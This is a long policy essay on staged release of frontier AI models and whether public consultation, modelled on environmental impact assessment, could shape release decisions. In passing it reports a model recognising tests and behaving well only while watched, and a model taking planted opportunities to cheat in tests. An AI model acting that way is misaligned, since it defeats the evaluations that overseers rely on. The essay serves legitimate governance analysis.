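# Public review of staged deployment plans for frontier AI, and whether consultation changes the outcome

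## Staged deployment plans and the steps of a public review

Developers of the most capable AI models often release them in steps, first to a few chosen users and later to nearly everyone. A deployment plan states who gets access at each step, which safeguards apply, and what has to be true before the developer moves on. In a public review, people outside the developer and the government could read the plan, comment on it and receive a reasoned answer before the decision. Public authorities have handled roads, dams and power stations in roughly this way since the 1970s, through environmental impact assessment. Using the same procedure for AI models is so far only a proposal, and the main doubt is whether public comments would change a release or just make it easier to defend.

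### Frontier models, and why developers stage them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. OpenAI's text generator GPT-2 was a frontier model in 2019 because it could write coherent paragraphs, while the frontier models of 2026 find unknown security holes in operating systems. Researchers differ over what else the term should imply. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier models by breadth, as general-purpose systems that can do a wide range of tasks. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper on what to do when a released model turns out to be dangerous, uses a narrower definition that also requires good reason to believe the model could threaten public safety. Under the narrower definition, somebody has to judge the danger before anyone knows whether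 the model counts as frontier, which is a problem if the review is meant to make that judgement.

Developers usually give two reasons for staging. The first is that laboratory tests miss some risks. OpenAI (2024), in a comment to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, argued that testing cannot predict all the ways people will use or abuse a model, so a developer has to learn some of them from real use. O'Brien and colleagues give three reasons why tests fall short. Some risks appear only when a model interacts with other software or is targeted by attackers who have plenty of time. A deceptive model might recognise a test and behave well until it is over. Users also keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release, by connecting it to tools or running it in a loop. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, a company raises the number of requests customers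 may send per hour. That small change makes autonomous agents practical for the first time, and some of the agents become part of a campaign to destabilise a small country. Tests before release could easily have missed this risk, since the model itself had not changed.

The first users of a staged release are nearly always people whom the developer trusts, and they don't use a model the way criminals would. A month with 50 banks and software firms should turn up accidents, odd failures and useful applications, but little evidence about malicious use. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) recognized part of this problem in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* and proposed that a neutral third party choose who gets early access, so that the first users would cover a wider range of uses.

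The second reason is to give defenders time. A model that finds flaws in software is as useful to attackers as to defenders, so it matters who gets it first. OpenAI compared early access for the operators of critical infrastructure to responsible disclosure, in which security researchers keep a flaw secret until the software's owner has had time to fix it. By August 2026, OpenAI had made this the main argument for a programme of restricted access, in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026).

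Developers may also stage a release for commercial reasons. When OpenAI put GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, behind a paid interface in 2020, it said its reasons included funding its research and being able to respond to misuse more easily. There is nothing wrong with the commercial motive, but a stage meant for safety can look the same from outside as one meant for sales, and readers of the plan need to know which it is.

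### What a developer can stage

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023), the standard classification of release options, sorts releases into six levels of access: fully closed, where nobody outside the developer can use the system; gradual or staged; hosted, where people use the model through a website or an app on the developer's servers; access through a cloud service or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software call the model; downloadable; and fully open, where the training data and the code are public as well. Staged release is more a movement between levels than a level of its own. GPT-2, for example, began as a staged release and ended as a downloadable one.

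Solaiman defines staged release as release "over a predetermined amount of time". A calendar is only half of what a plan needs, though. If nothing except the date decides when the next stage begins, the developer will move on whatever the first stage brought to light. The other half is a gate, meaning a condition that must hold before the next stage can open. (Solaiman uses "gating" for something else, the selection of who may use a system.)

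The most obvious way to stage a release is to add users gradually, but a developer can also hold back capabilities, for example by publishing a smaller model first or by disabling fine-tuning (further training on new data). It can vary the safeguards, so that the same model refuses a request from an ordinary customer but answers it for an approved security team. It can also release the model region by region. Solaiman mentions blocking access in an area at war, which would prevent some disinformation but also cut off everyone there with a legitimate use for the system.

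Publishing a model's weights is a special case because the developer cannot undo it. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines. While the weights stay on the developer's servers, the developer can bar a user, slow the traffic or change the filters. After publication, it can do none of this to the downloaded copies, and a user with modest skill can often strip the safeguards out. OpenAI said that it and Microsoft had cut off state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, and that it could not have done so if the hackers had been running the models on their own hardware. O'Brien and colleagues leave open models out of their scheme because they judge the restrictions largely unenforceable there.

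A developer can also lose control of the weights without deciding to publish them. In 2022, Stability AI planned to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages, starting with a hosted version, but somebody leaked the weights 12 days later.

Publishing weights can still be part of a plan, but it belongs at the end, behind the most demanding gate, because it is the only step that cannot be reversed. Openness lets outsiders audit a model and keeps power from concentrating in a few rich companies. Solaiman treats the conflict between these benefits and the control of risk as the central difficulty of the subject.

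### Three stage designs

GPT-2 is still the release with the best public documentation of its stages. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI released progressively larger versions of the model: 124 million parameters in February 2019, 355 million in May, 774 million in August, and the full model, with about 1.5 billion, in November. OpenAI was worried about fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. With the May version, it also published a collection of texts generated by all four sizes, so that others could start building detectors for models they did not yet have.

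Four research partners worked on the model in the meantime:

- Cornell University studied how easily people fall for disinformation that a language model writes.
- The Middlebury Institute of International Studies, through its centre on terrorism and extremism, looked at how extremists might use GPT-2.
- The University of Oregon developed probes for bias in the model's output.
- The University of Texas at Austin studied whether statistical methods can still detect GPT-2's text after somebody has fine-tuned the model.

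Some of this bore directly on the next step. The Cornell group, for instance, found that increasing model size made the text harder for human readers to spot, but with diminishing returns, which made the largest version look less alarming. OpenAI's staff monitored public forums and saw talk of misuse but no direct misuse, and the talk had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues concede that this kind of monitoring does not reach states and other skilled groups, so the evidence was thinnest for the actors with the most resources to misuse the model. OpenAI also did not fully control the pace of release, because students at two universities replicated GPT-2 during the year and one group published its copy.

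When OpenAI released the full model, it cited minimal evidence of misuse, the good uses it had seen and what it had learned from partners. These reasons were sensible, but none was a threshold that an outsider could have written down in February and checked in November. Each stage was also irreversible, because anyone who wanted the released model could get a copy, and the only protection was that OpenAI was still withholding a larger one.

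Anthropic staged the release of its model Claude Mythos Preview differently, by limiting who could use it. On 7 April 2026, it announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that eleven partners, among them Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, would use the model to find and repair flaws in important software, and that more than 40 other organisations also had access. Anthropic reported that the model had already found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It had no plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It aimed eventually to offer models of this class widely, once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous output, and it planned to try new safeguards first on a less dangerous Opus model. This last step is worth copying because it tests the safeguards in a separate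 stage, on a model whose failures would do less harm.

On 2 June, Anthropic began the second stage by adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which had to meet security requirements before it got access (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). By then, the first 50 or so had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to patching them. Anthropic also expected many other companies to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. If that was right, the head start would end whatever Anthropic planned. Anthropic still required "highly robust safeguards" before general release, and said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, anybody else had developed them. Neither announcement gave a measure of robustness, so a reader could not have told whether Anthropic had met this condition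 or dropped it. On 6 October, Anthropic replaced the arrangement with three tiers of access, for which security teams can apply, and moved the Glasswing members into one of them.

OpenAI staged the September 2026 release of GPT-6 Astra by both users and safeguards. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), the company classed it as its first model at the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. Under OpenAI's rules, a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severities in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a single high-level goal. A small group of testers would get access for advanced security work first, then defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue. The general rollout began on 3 September with a limited set of organisations, and OpenAI promised in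 *GPT-6 Astra* that developers and users of four paid ChatGPT plans would get access within days. Users on the free tier and the cheapest paid plan did not get access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*.

An OpenAI help page describes the access tiers and which models refuse less in each. Ordinary customers get Astra with standard safeguards. Organisations approved for the higher tier, Daybreak Red, get reduced refusals. Daybreak Blue users get reduced refusals on Astra only if their organisation also has Red approval, which looks narrower than what OpenAI announced on 1 September. Individuals cannot apply for Red. OpenAI decides each application itself, based on factors including identity checks, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen security more broadly.

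OpenAI published more evidence before releasing Astra than it had for GPT-2. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulated environment with planted opportunities to cheat, GPT-5.6 Sol took them in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", but did not say what test results would have been inadequate.

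The stages had also become shorter. GPT-2's lasted about three months each. OpenAI began rolling out Astra two days after describing its dangers, and paying members of the public got access within days of the first organisations. Solaiman estimates that serious research on a system's social effects takes at least several weeks, often months and sometimes years.

### What a plan has to contain

Both developers told the public a good deal, but for each of the three releases they left out something an outsider would have needed to judge it in advance, usually the gates (the conditions for moving to the next stage). A plan needs seven things to withstand public review.

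1. The purpose of the release, in terms that leave more than one way to achieve it. If the purpose is to repair critical software, access for 200 organisations may be enough; if it is to sell the best assistant on the market, it never will be.
2. The stages, with the number and kind of users, the countries and the planned length of each.
3. The safeguards at each stage, including which of them loosen later and for whom.
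4. The gates, which the developer fixes before the evidence comes in. Somebody who writes the condition afterwards will tend to write one that the model has already met.
5. The evidence for each gate: which test, on which version of the model, by whom, and with what pass mark.
6. Who decides that a gate is open, and who picks the early users. Bommasani and colleagues suggested a neutral "staged release board" for the second job, partly because outside auditors may fear losing their access if they publish something unflattering.
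7. How to go back.

The last item gets the least attention, although it has the best worked-out answer. O'Brien and colleagues list five kinds of restriction that a developer can impose after release: blocking or limiting particular users, limiting how often people may use the model, limiting its capabilities or features, limiting the purposes for which people may use it, and shutting it down. They also want the developer to decide beforehand what would trigger a restriction and who can order it, and to arrange a fallback for customers who depend on the model. The fallback matters because a developer with a hospital or an emergency service among its customers will hesitate to switch anything off. In the scenario of the raised request limit, the company can reimpose the limit quickly because it exempts a short list of safety-critical customers approved in advance.

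### A worked example: Model M

Model M is a hypothetical model that its developer wants to sell as a general assistant. It is also good at finding flaws in software. The deployment plan has three stages, and the weights stay on the developer's servers throughout.

| Stage | Access | Length | Gate that must be met before the stage opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 vetted organisations | 30 days | An outside laboratory has repeated the developer's tests for dangerous capabilities, and each organisation has passed a security check |
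| 2 | Anyone who pays, through an interface with misuse filters | 60 days | Stage 1 has run its 30 days with no serious incident left unresolved, and the filters stop at least 95 per cent of a set of harmful requests that the laboratory keeps secret |
| 3 | General availability, with the filters still on | No end date | Stage 2 has run its 60 days, the developer has closed every confirmed case of serious misuse, and software owners have repaired 90 per cent of the critical flaws found in stage 1 |

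If everything goes well, general availability begins on day 91. If a serious incident occurs, the developer returns to the previous stage within 24 hours, or shuts the model down if it is in stage 1. The developer itself decides whether the condition at each gate is met.

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer's filters have a 95 per cent chance of stopping each harmful request, and that an attacker words the same request in 20 different ways. If the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one gets through would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. To keep that chance below 5 per cent, the filters would have to stop about 99.7 per cent of single requests. Real attempts are not independent, and a developer can bar an account well before the twentieth attempt, so the true figure could be much higher or lower. Still, stopping 95 per cent of requests and stopping 95 per cent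 of attackers are very different conditions for moving to the next stage. A commenter could point this out in a paragraph, provided that the plan gave the number and was published before the stage began.

### The review sequence, and where the analogy is weak

Environmental impact assessment has a standard order of steps. Screening determines whether a proposal needs a full review. Scoping determines which effects and questions the review will cover. For Model M, these would certainly include cyberattacks and perhaps effects on jobs. The comparison of alternatives then compares the developer's plan with other ways of meeting its purpose, such as a first stage of 120 days or a version that cannot write working attacks, and with no release. During the consultation, outsiders read the documents and comment. The decision follows, with reasons and answers to the comments. Monitoring then checks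 whether the effects match the assessment's predictions.

The US National Environmental Policy Act, in force since 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major actions, and the alternatives, before they act. The EU Environmental Impact Assessment Directive, dating from 1985, requires an assessment of projects likely to have significant environmental effects before an authority approves them. It also entitles the public concerned to comment while all options are still open.

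Parts of the sequence suit a staged release well. Monitoring in one stage supplies the evidence for the next gate, so a review could return to the plan at each step, which is hard to do with a dam. The sequence also adds to the risk management that developers already practise. Ziosi and colleagues divide that process into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation of risk. These steps are used to decide whether a risk is acceptable or can be made so, but they do not require anyone to consider whether a different release would have served the same purpose with less risk. Most risk management standards also include consultation alongside these steps, but Ziosi and colleagues left it out to keep their survey manageable.

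This proposal, however, is based on an analogy. Neither law covers a private company's release of software, and current reviews of frontier models take other forms.

The first problem is that a developer may replace a model before a public review of it is finished, whereas a bridge will stand for a century after it is assessed. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for Astra's successor, is dated 17 November 2026, 75 days after Astra's rollout began. On that timetable, Model M would have had a successor during its second stage, and a six-month public review would have ended when few people still used the model. One solution is to review the plan for a whole class of models and reopen the review only when a new version exceeds the plan's limits. A developer can also withdraw a hosted model in an afternoon, so a mistake in the assessment is easier to correct than it would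 be for a bridge.

The effects of a model also have no fixed location. When an airport is proposed, the people who live nearby know it could affect them, and the authority knows where to send the notice. Anthropic estimated that, for most of its new Glasswing partners, a major attack on the partner's software could affect more than 100 million people. Few of those people will ever use the model, and many live in countries where neither the developer nor the reviewing authority has an office. A rule that invites "the public concerned" therefore invites almost everybody, and in practice the people who respond tend to be those who already follow the subject.

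The weakest point, to my mind's eye of any planning lawyer, is that there is usually nobody to refuse consent.

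## Who reviews frontier AI releases now, and what the public can see

In June 2026, the US government took a step similar to refusing consent for two models already on the market. On 12 June, the Department of Commerce used its export-control powers to make Anthropic suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including foreign employees inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours. According to the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), written by five Democratic senators and dated 3 August, the department and Anthropic then negotiated in private, a defined group of trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and the department lifted the controls on 30 June. Officials did not at first disclose the security concern, which was reportedly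 a narrow jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards.

OpenAI limited its next release at the government's request, without an order. On 26 June, the company launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he had planned an open launch. The government reportedly agreed to a broad launch on 8 July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critique from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, focuses on both episodes.

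So someone can stop the release of a frontier model in the United States, at least for a few weeks. But the public could not see or comment on the standard either company had to meet. We can compare the current arrangements by asking who sees the plan before the release, when they see it, whether the public can comment, whether anyone has to answer, and whether anyone can stop the release.

### The US order and its unpublished framework

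The main federal procedure comes from Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, ten days before the export controls. It directed officials to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer can ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides with the help of a classified test of cyber capabilities. The developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose the trusted partners who will get it early. Under the order, these provisions cannot be read as authorising a compulsory licence.

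In the order, the 30 days come before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners". News reports often describe them as coming before public release, which is usually much later. For Model M, the government would examine the model in the month before stage 1 and could help pick the 50 organisations. The order does not provide for a second examination before stage 2, when anyone who pays can use the model and the evidence from stage 1 is available. It also gives officials access to the model rather than to a plan with stages, safeguards and gates. The framework may include a request for such a plan, but few people outside the government and the companies it consulted would know whether it does.

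Officials finished the framework by their 1 August deadline. An official confirmed this two days later but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. On 4 August, representatives of Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies went to Washington to discuss it. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish the framework, and that it was unclear whether the text under discussion was final.

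Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people who were briefed on the White House meetings. According to their account in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either, and excludes open models. If so, it doesn't apply to open models even though theirs is the only kind of release that nobody can reverse.

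The public may not learn that a review took place. Neither the government nor the developer has to publish the results or disclose that the developer took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. People know that the government reviewed GPT-6 Astra because Altman chose to mention it. His description of the process as "productive" is hard to check.

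It is disputed whether the framework is really voluntary. The Center for American Progress argues that the export controls work as a threat against any developer that declines a request, and that the government now has a licensing system that Congress never voted for. The think tank opposes the administration, but the senators give the same dates for the main events. Still, one use of export controls and one granted request are a small sample, and OpenAI may have had its own reasons to cooperate. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for legislators, raises the opposite worry, that a major developer might stay out and leave a gap.

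This dispute matters for public review because comments need to go to someone who can act on them. If officials can in practice hold back a model, they could take public comments into account, but they currently have no duty to ask for any.

### The dispute over secrecy

On 7 August, the non-profit Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the law that gives the public access to federal records. It also asked who took part, on what terms and under what legal authority. The agencies produced nothing, and Protect Democracy sued in early September. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argued for fast treatment, saying that new models were already going through the review and that the value of the records "is measured in weeks".

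A broader protest followed on 9 September with Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Its 28 signatories range from Public Citizen, a consumer group on the left, to Americans for Prosperity on the right. They argued that a government with priority access to these models, and the power to restrict everyone else's access, should explain its standards and procedures to the public. They also argued that if only the largest companies know the rules, small and open-source developers cannot prepare for them, and the large companies may shape the rules to suit themselves. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, found that the administration had generally excluded smaller and open-source companies from the discussions, although Forlini's sources placed some smaller firms at the August meeting.

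The signatories accepted that the government may have good reasons to withhold parts of the evaluation. The White House has defended this secrecy as legitimate, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued*, and the case for keeping the test methods secret is strong. Once a test of hacking skill is public, its tasks can end up in the training data of later models, by accident or on purpose, and a high score is then weak evidence of skill. The tasks would also show attackers which operations officials believe a model can almost perform. Model M's filter tests depend on the same kind of secrecy.

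There seems to be much less reason to keep the length of a review, or the identity of the official who decides, secret. Whether to name the trusted partners is less clear, because attackers could use a list of organisations with access to a powerful hacking tool to choose targets. The criteria for choosing partners could be published without that risk.

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, offers the most worked-out compromise. She concedes that a security review before release is reasonable and takes export control as her precedent. For decades, the government published the technical limits that brought a product under control, such as key lengths for encryption, while its methods of assessment stayed classified. Companies could work out their obligations without learning how the government tested anything. For frontier models, she would have the government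 publish:

- the categories of capability that trigger a review, so that a developer can predict before training ends whether its model will need one;
- a maximum length for the review, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power;
- the possible outcomes, which run from permission to proceed, through conditions, limited deployment and a bounded delay, to a restriction under a named law, each with a written rationale tied to published standards;
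- yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, for how long and with what result, and a prompt notice with reasons whenever a review ends in a restriction.

She would also publish the criteria for early access, which about 100 organisations had by August, and let developers appeal.

This would be a large improvement, and most of it could be done without weakening the government's security, but it has limits as a basis for public review. People could see from a published threshold which models get a review, but not the gates in a particular developer's plan. If a gate refers to a secret test, a commenter can argue that 95 per cent is too low but not that the test measures the wrong thing, so somebody independent with access to the test would have to vouch for it. De Mooy's deadline also reverses the usual position in planning law, where a project without consent does not go ahead.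 The public would mostly receive information after a review had ended. Her proposal includes no period for comment on a release, and the 28 organisations did not ask for one, though they wanted the framework itself published and developed in the open.

As of 4 December, there was no report that the government had since published the framework. Gold (2026), in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, reported that it was still unreleased on 6 October, when two Democratic senators asked about the industry's influence on it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, described it as unpublished a week later. On 30 October, the agencies answered Protect Democracy's request by withholding every record they had found. There were 30 records, totaling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an article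 on a little-known site that describes the government's own index of the documents. One is a seven-page text called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July.

The agencies relied on three exemptions for the seven-page text. Exemption 1 protects classified information, exemption 3 covers records that another statute keeps secret, and exemption 5 protects privileged communications within and between agencies. Exemption 5 looks weakest if officials showed the companies the same text four days after its date, because a document shared with the industry is no longer purely internal. The government may still win on the other two, at least for parts of the text.

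The refusal came 12 weeks after the request, and Model M would go from its first 50 users to general availability in about 13 weeks. Freedom of information law may eventually make the rules public, but it is far too slow for anyone who wants to comment on a particular release.

### Testing by government institutes

Government scientists were testing frontier models before the order. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does this work. NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI allowed it to receive major new models before and after their release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every frontier developer. According to De Mooy, the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing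 its assessments days after Trump signed the order.

The UK's AI Security Institute likewise tests models before release by agreement with developers. It has published some of its findings, which gives outsiders better evidence than the developer's own claims, but it has no legal power to delay a release. Neither institute has to consult the public about a model. A public review would need the expert evidence they supply, because few commenters can test a model's ability to break into a network. But results published after launch can inform comments only on the next stage, if there is one.

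### Europe, California and New York

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate their models, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. Developers may show that they comply by signing the Code of Practice, which sets out these duties in more detail. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time it goes on the market, with a short delay allowed in some cases. The report must justify the decision to proceed and describe how the developer made it, including whether outside input informed it. The Code does not require developers to seek input from the public.

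The public sees less than the AI Office does. The Code provides for public summaries of the safety documents, with sensitive material removed, where these are needed to assess or reduce the risks. The European Commission does not approve models in advance, but it can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, though this comes too late if the model's weights are already public. Since August 2026 it can also fine a developer that does not comply.

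California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives the public the most to read. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report on each new model by the time they deploy it, including a summary of their risk assessments. The law can give some legal force to a publicly stated condition for wider access. If a developer's framework says it will not widen access until an outside laboratory has tested the filters, and it widens access before that test, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty. But the developer writes its own framework and can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons.

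The report on a new model must also give people a way to contact the developer. This is the closest these laws come to a comment procedure, but they set no comment period and do not require the developer to reply or wait. Under the law, sharing a model mainly so that others can develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment. Model M's developer could therefore argue that stage 1 is an evaluation and publish its report on day 31, when paying customers get access. By then, the 50 organisations would have used the model for a month, and the public would have had no document to comment on.

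New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, similarly requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. They must also report serious incidents to the state. The Act does not require approval before release.

### The White House Accord

In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord with the White House on the internal control of AI. Details emerged at a meeting on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company agreed that by 31 December it would form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, when a board committee should also have met to review the company's compliance.

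An auditor with access to internal documents could learn things the public cannot. But the milestones do not include publishing the auditor's findings or giving the auditor power to hold back a model.

### Does any law require public comment on a release?

| Regime | Who sees the plan? | When? | Can the public comment on it? | Must anyone answer? | Can anyone stop the release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
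| US Executive Order 14409 | Federal agencies get the model; whether they get a plan is not public | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get access | No | No | Not under the order, though officials have used export controls |
| US and UK government institutes | Institute staff get the model | Before release, by agreement | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The AI Office gets a model report; the public may get a summary | The office, usually by market launch; no fixed date for the public | No | No | No prior approval, but the Commission can order a restriction or recall |
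| California SB 53 | The public gets the safety framework and a model report | At or before deployment | No, only a contact channel | No | No prior approval |
| New York RAISE Act | The public gets the safety framework | From January 2027 | No | No | No prior approval |
| White House Accord | The company's own team, its auditor and its board committee monitor safety | Milestones to 31 January 2027 | No | No | No outside power in the milestones |

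None of the regimes in the table requires a developer or an authority to take public comments on a particular model before its release. The finding is firmest for the federal order, whose full text contains no comment step and no duty to publish anything about a review. The unpublished framework could contain a comment procedure, but this seems unlikely because the public would need to know about it to take part. For the European, Californian and New York laws, the finding is based on their main duties, not on a check of every clause. It is untested for Illinois' SB 315, another state law on frontier AI.

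The finding is also limited to comments on releases. Authorities do consult the public on general rules for AI, as the EU did on its Code, and a developer may ask for comments on a plan. But someone who reads everything SB 53 makes public and finds a flaw in Model M's second gate has no right to a reply.

### What the proposals would change

On 18 November, California's government published the report *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. As summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), its recommendations would go well beyond SB 53. The state would set minimum standards, and companies would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state could order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs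 its own successor without human input. The headline recommendations would greatly expand the role of the state and independent testers, but they include no role for the public before a release.

The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House. The original text would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's revised version of 19 November would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the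 changes.

None of the reported changes would let the public comment before a release. The revision could still matter a good deal for public review, because it would allow states to impose new duties of risk transparency, which the original bill would have barred. A state law that made developers publish a plan and answer comments on it might well count as such a duty.

The American AI Security Act, a less prominent bill, comes closest to a review of deployment plans. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, before releasing a covered model, or deploying one it had substantially modified, a developer would have to give the NSA the model, its safety tests and its deployment plans. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, and the developer could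 generally deploy only after carrying out the agency's recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead.

The bill would thus add two things that a public review needs and the executive order lacks, a plan that someone outside the company must receive and an authority that can require changes to it. But the reviewer would be an intelligence agency that works mostly in secret, and the bill as reported has no role for the public. Model M's plan widens access without changing the model, so whether it would be reviewed again before stages 2 and 3 would depend on whether wider access counts as a substantial modification.

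Three other proposals from 2026 remain untested on this point: the UK Commons committee report *Guardrails for growth: AI safety and security*, a standards body proposed by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and a bill drafted by Anthropic.

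## Screening: which deployments should be reviewed

Any law that let the public comment on AI releases would first have to define which releases need review. Developers adjust their models all the time, and a minor fix, such as repairing a menu, doesn't need a 60-day comment period. Screening limits the number of reviews, but if it exempts a release, the public will usually never get a chance to comment on it.

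### How environmental law screens

The EU Environmental Impact Assessment Directive divides projects into two lists. Projects on the first, such as nuclear power stations, motorways and airports with a runway of at least 2,100 metres, always need an assessment. For projects on the second, such as wind farms and shopping centres, each member state sets thresholds, examines cases one by one, or does both. The authority considers the project's size, location and likely effects, and must publish its reasons even when it decides no assessment is needed.

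US agencies rely more on exclusions. A categorical exclusion covers a type of action that normally has no significant effect on the environment, such as putting up a snow fence. If no exclusion fits, or if unusual circumstances make a normally harmless action risky, the agency can write a short environmental assessment. If it expects significant effects, it has to prepare a full environmental impact statement.

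The usual figures for how often each kind of review happens come from *National Environmental Policy Act* (2014), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. About 95 per cent of reviews were exclusions, less than 5 per cent were short assessments and less than 1 per cent were full statements. The White House council that oversees the Act estimated these shares because many agencies counted only full statements. The shares vary with what an agency does. The Forest Service reported 78 per cent exclusions, 20 per cent short assessments and 2 per cent full statements, while the Department of Energy reported 95, 2.6 and 2.4 per cent, counting some supplementary analyses with the full statements.

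The figures are more than a decade old, but the share of exclusions has probably not fallen much, because the Act has allowed agencies to use each other's exclusions since 2023. The council withdrew its government-wide regulations in 2025, but the three levels of review remain in the Act.

Under the rules GAO described, agencies had to invite public comment on a draft full statement but not on a short assessment, so the right to comment that people associate with environmental review was guaranteed in fewer than 1% of cases.

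An AI regulator could copy this structure, but it would have less experience to base exclusions on. Federal agencies created most of their exclusions by examining their existing activities, according to the Congressional Research Service. For frontier models, it seems safe to exclude price changes, translated menus and repairs that don't change the model's abilities or safeguards. A list of releases that always need review could start with those that publish a frontier model's weights. Most other releases would fall in between, and the regulator would need triggers to sort them.

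### Compute and revenue

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model is among the most capable, and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold ten times higher, 10²⁶. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore exceed the EU threshold but not the two state thresholds.

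A major advantage of screening by training compute is that developers know the figure early. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell developers to estimate it before the main training run, and to notify the Commission within two weeks if they expect to exceed the threshold. A public review could start then, months before anyone can test the finished model.

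But compute measures the effort that went into training a model, not how dangerous the model is. De Mooy points out that developers can arrange their training to stay under a threshold, that better algorithms produce the same abilities with less compute, and that a small amount of further training can change what a model can do without taking it over the threshold. If the compute needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in 2026 would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in 2029, an eighth as much, and a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ would miss it.

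A fixed threshold also catches more and more models that are no longer exceptional. In the EU, a developer can contest the classification by proving that its model does not match the most advanced ones, but it cannot rely on its safeguards. The European Commission takes the view that a model with dangerous abilities still poses the risk, however well the developer plans to contain it. Environmental law is more lenient and lets an authority consider planned protective measures when it screens a project. The stricter rule makes more sense for frontier models, because whether the safeguards work is one of the main questions for the review. Under the more lenient rule, Model M's developer could avoid a review by promising the same misuse filters that commenters would want to question.

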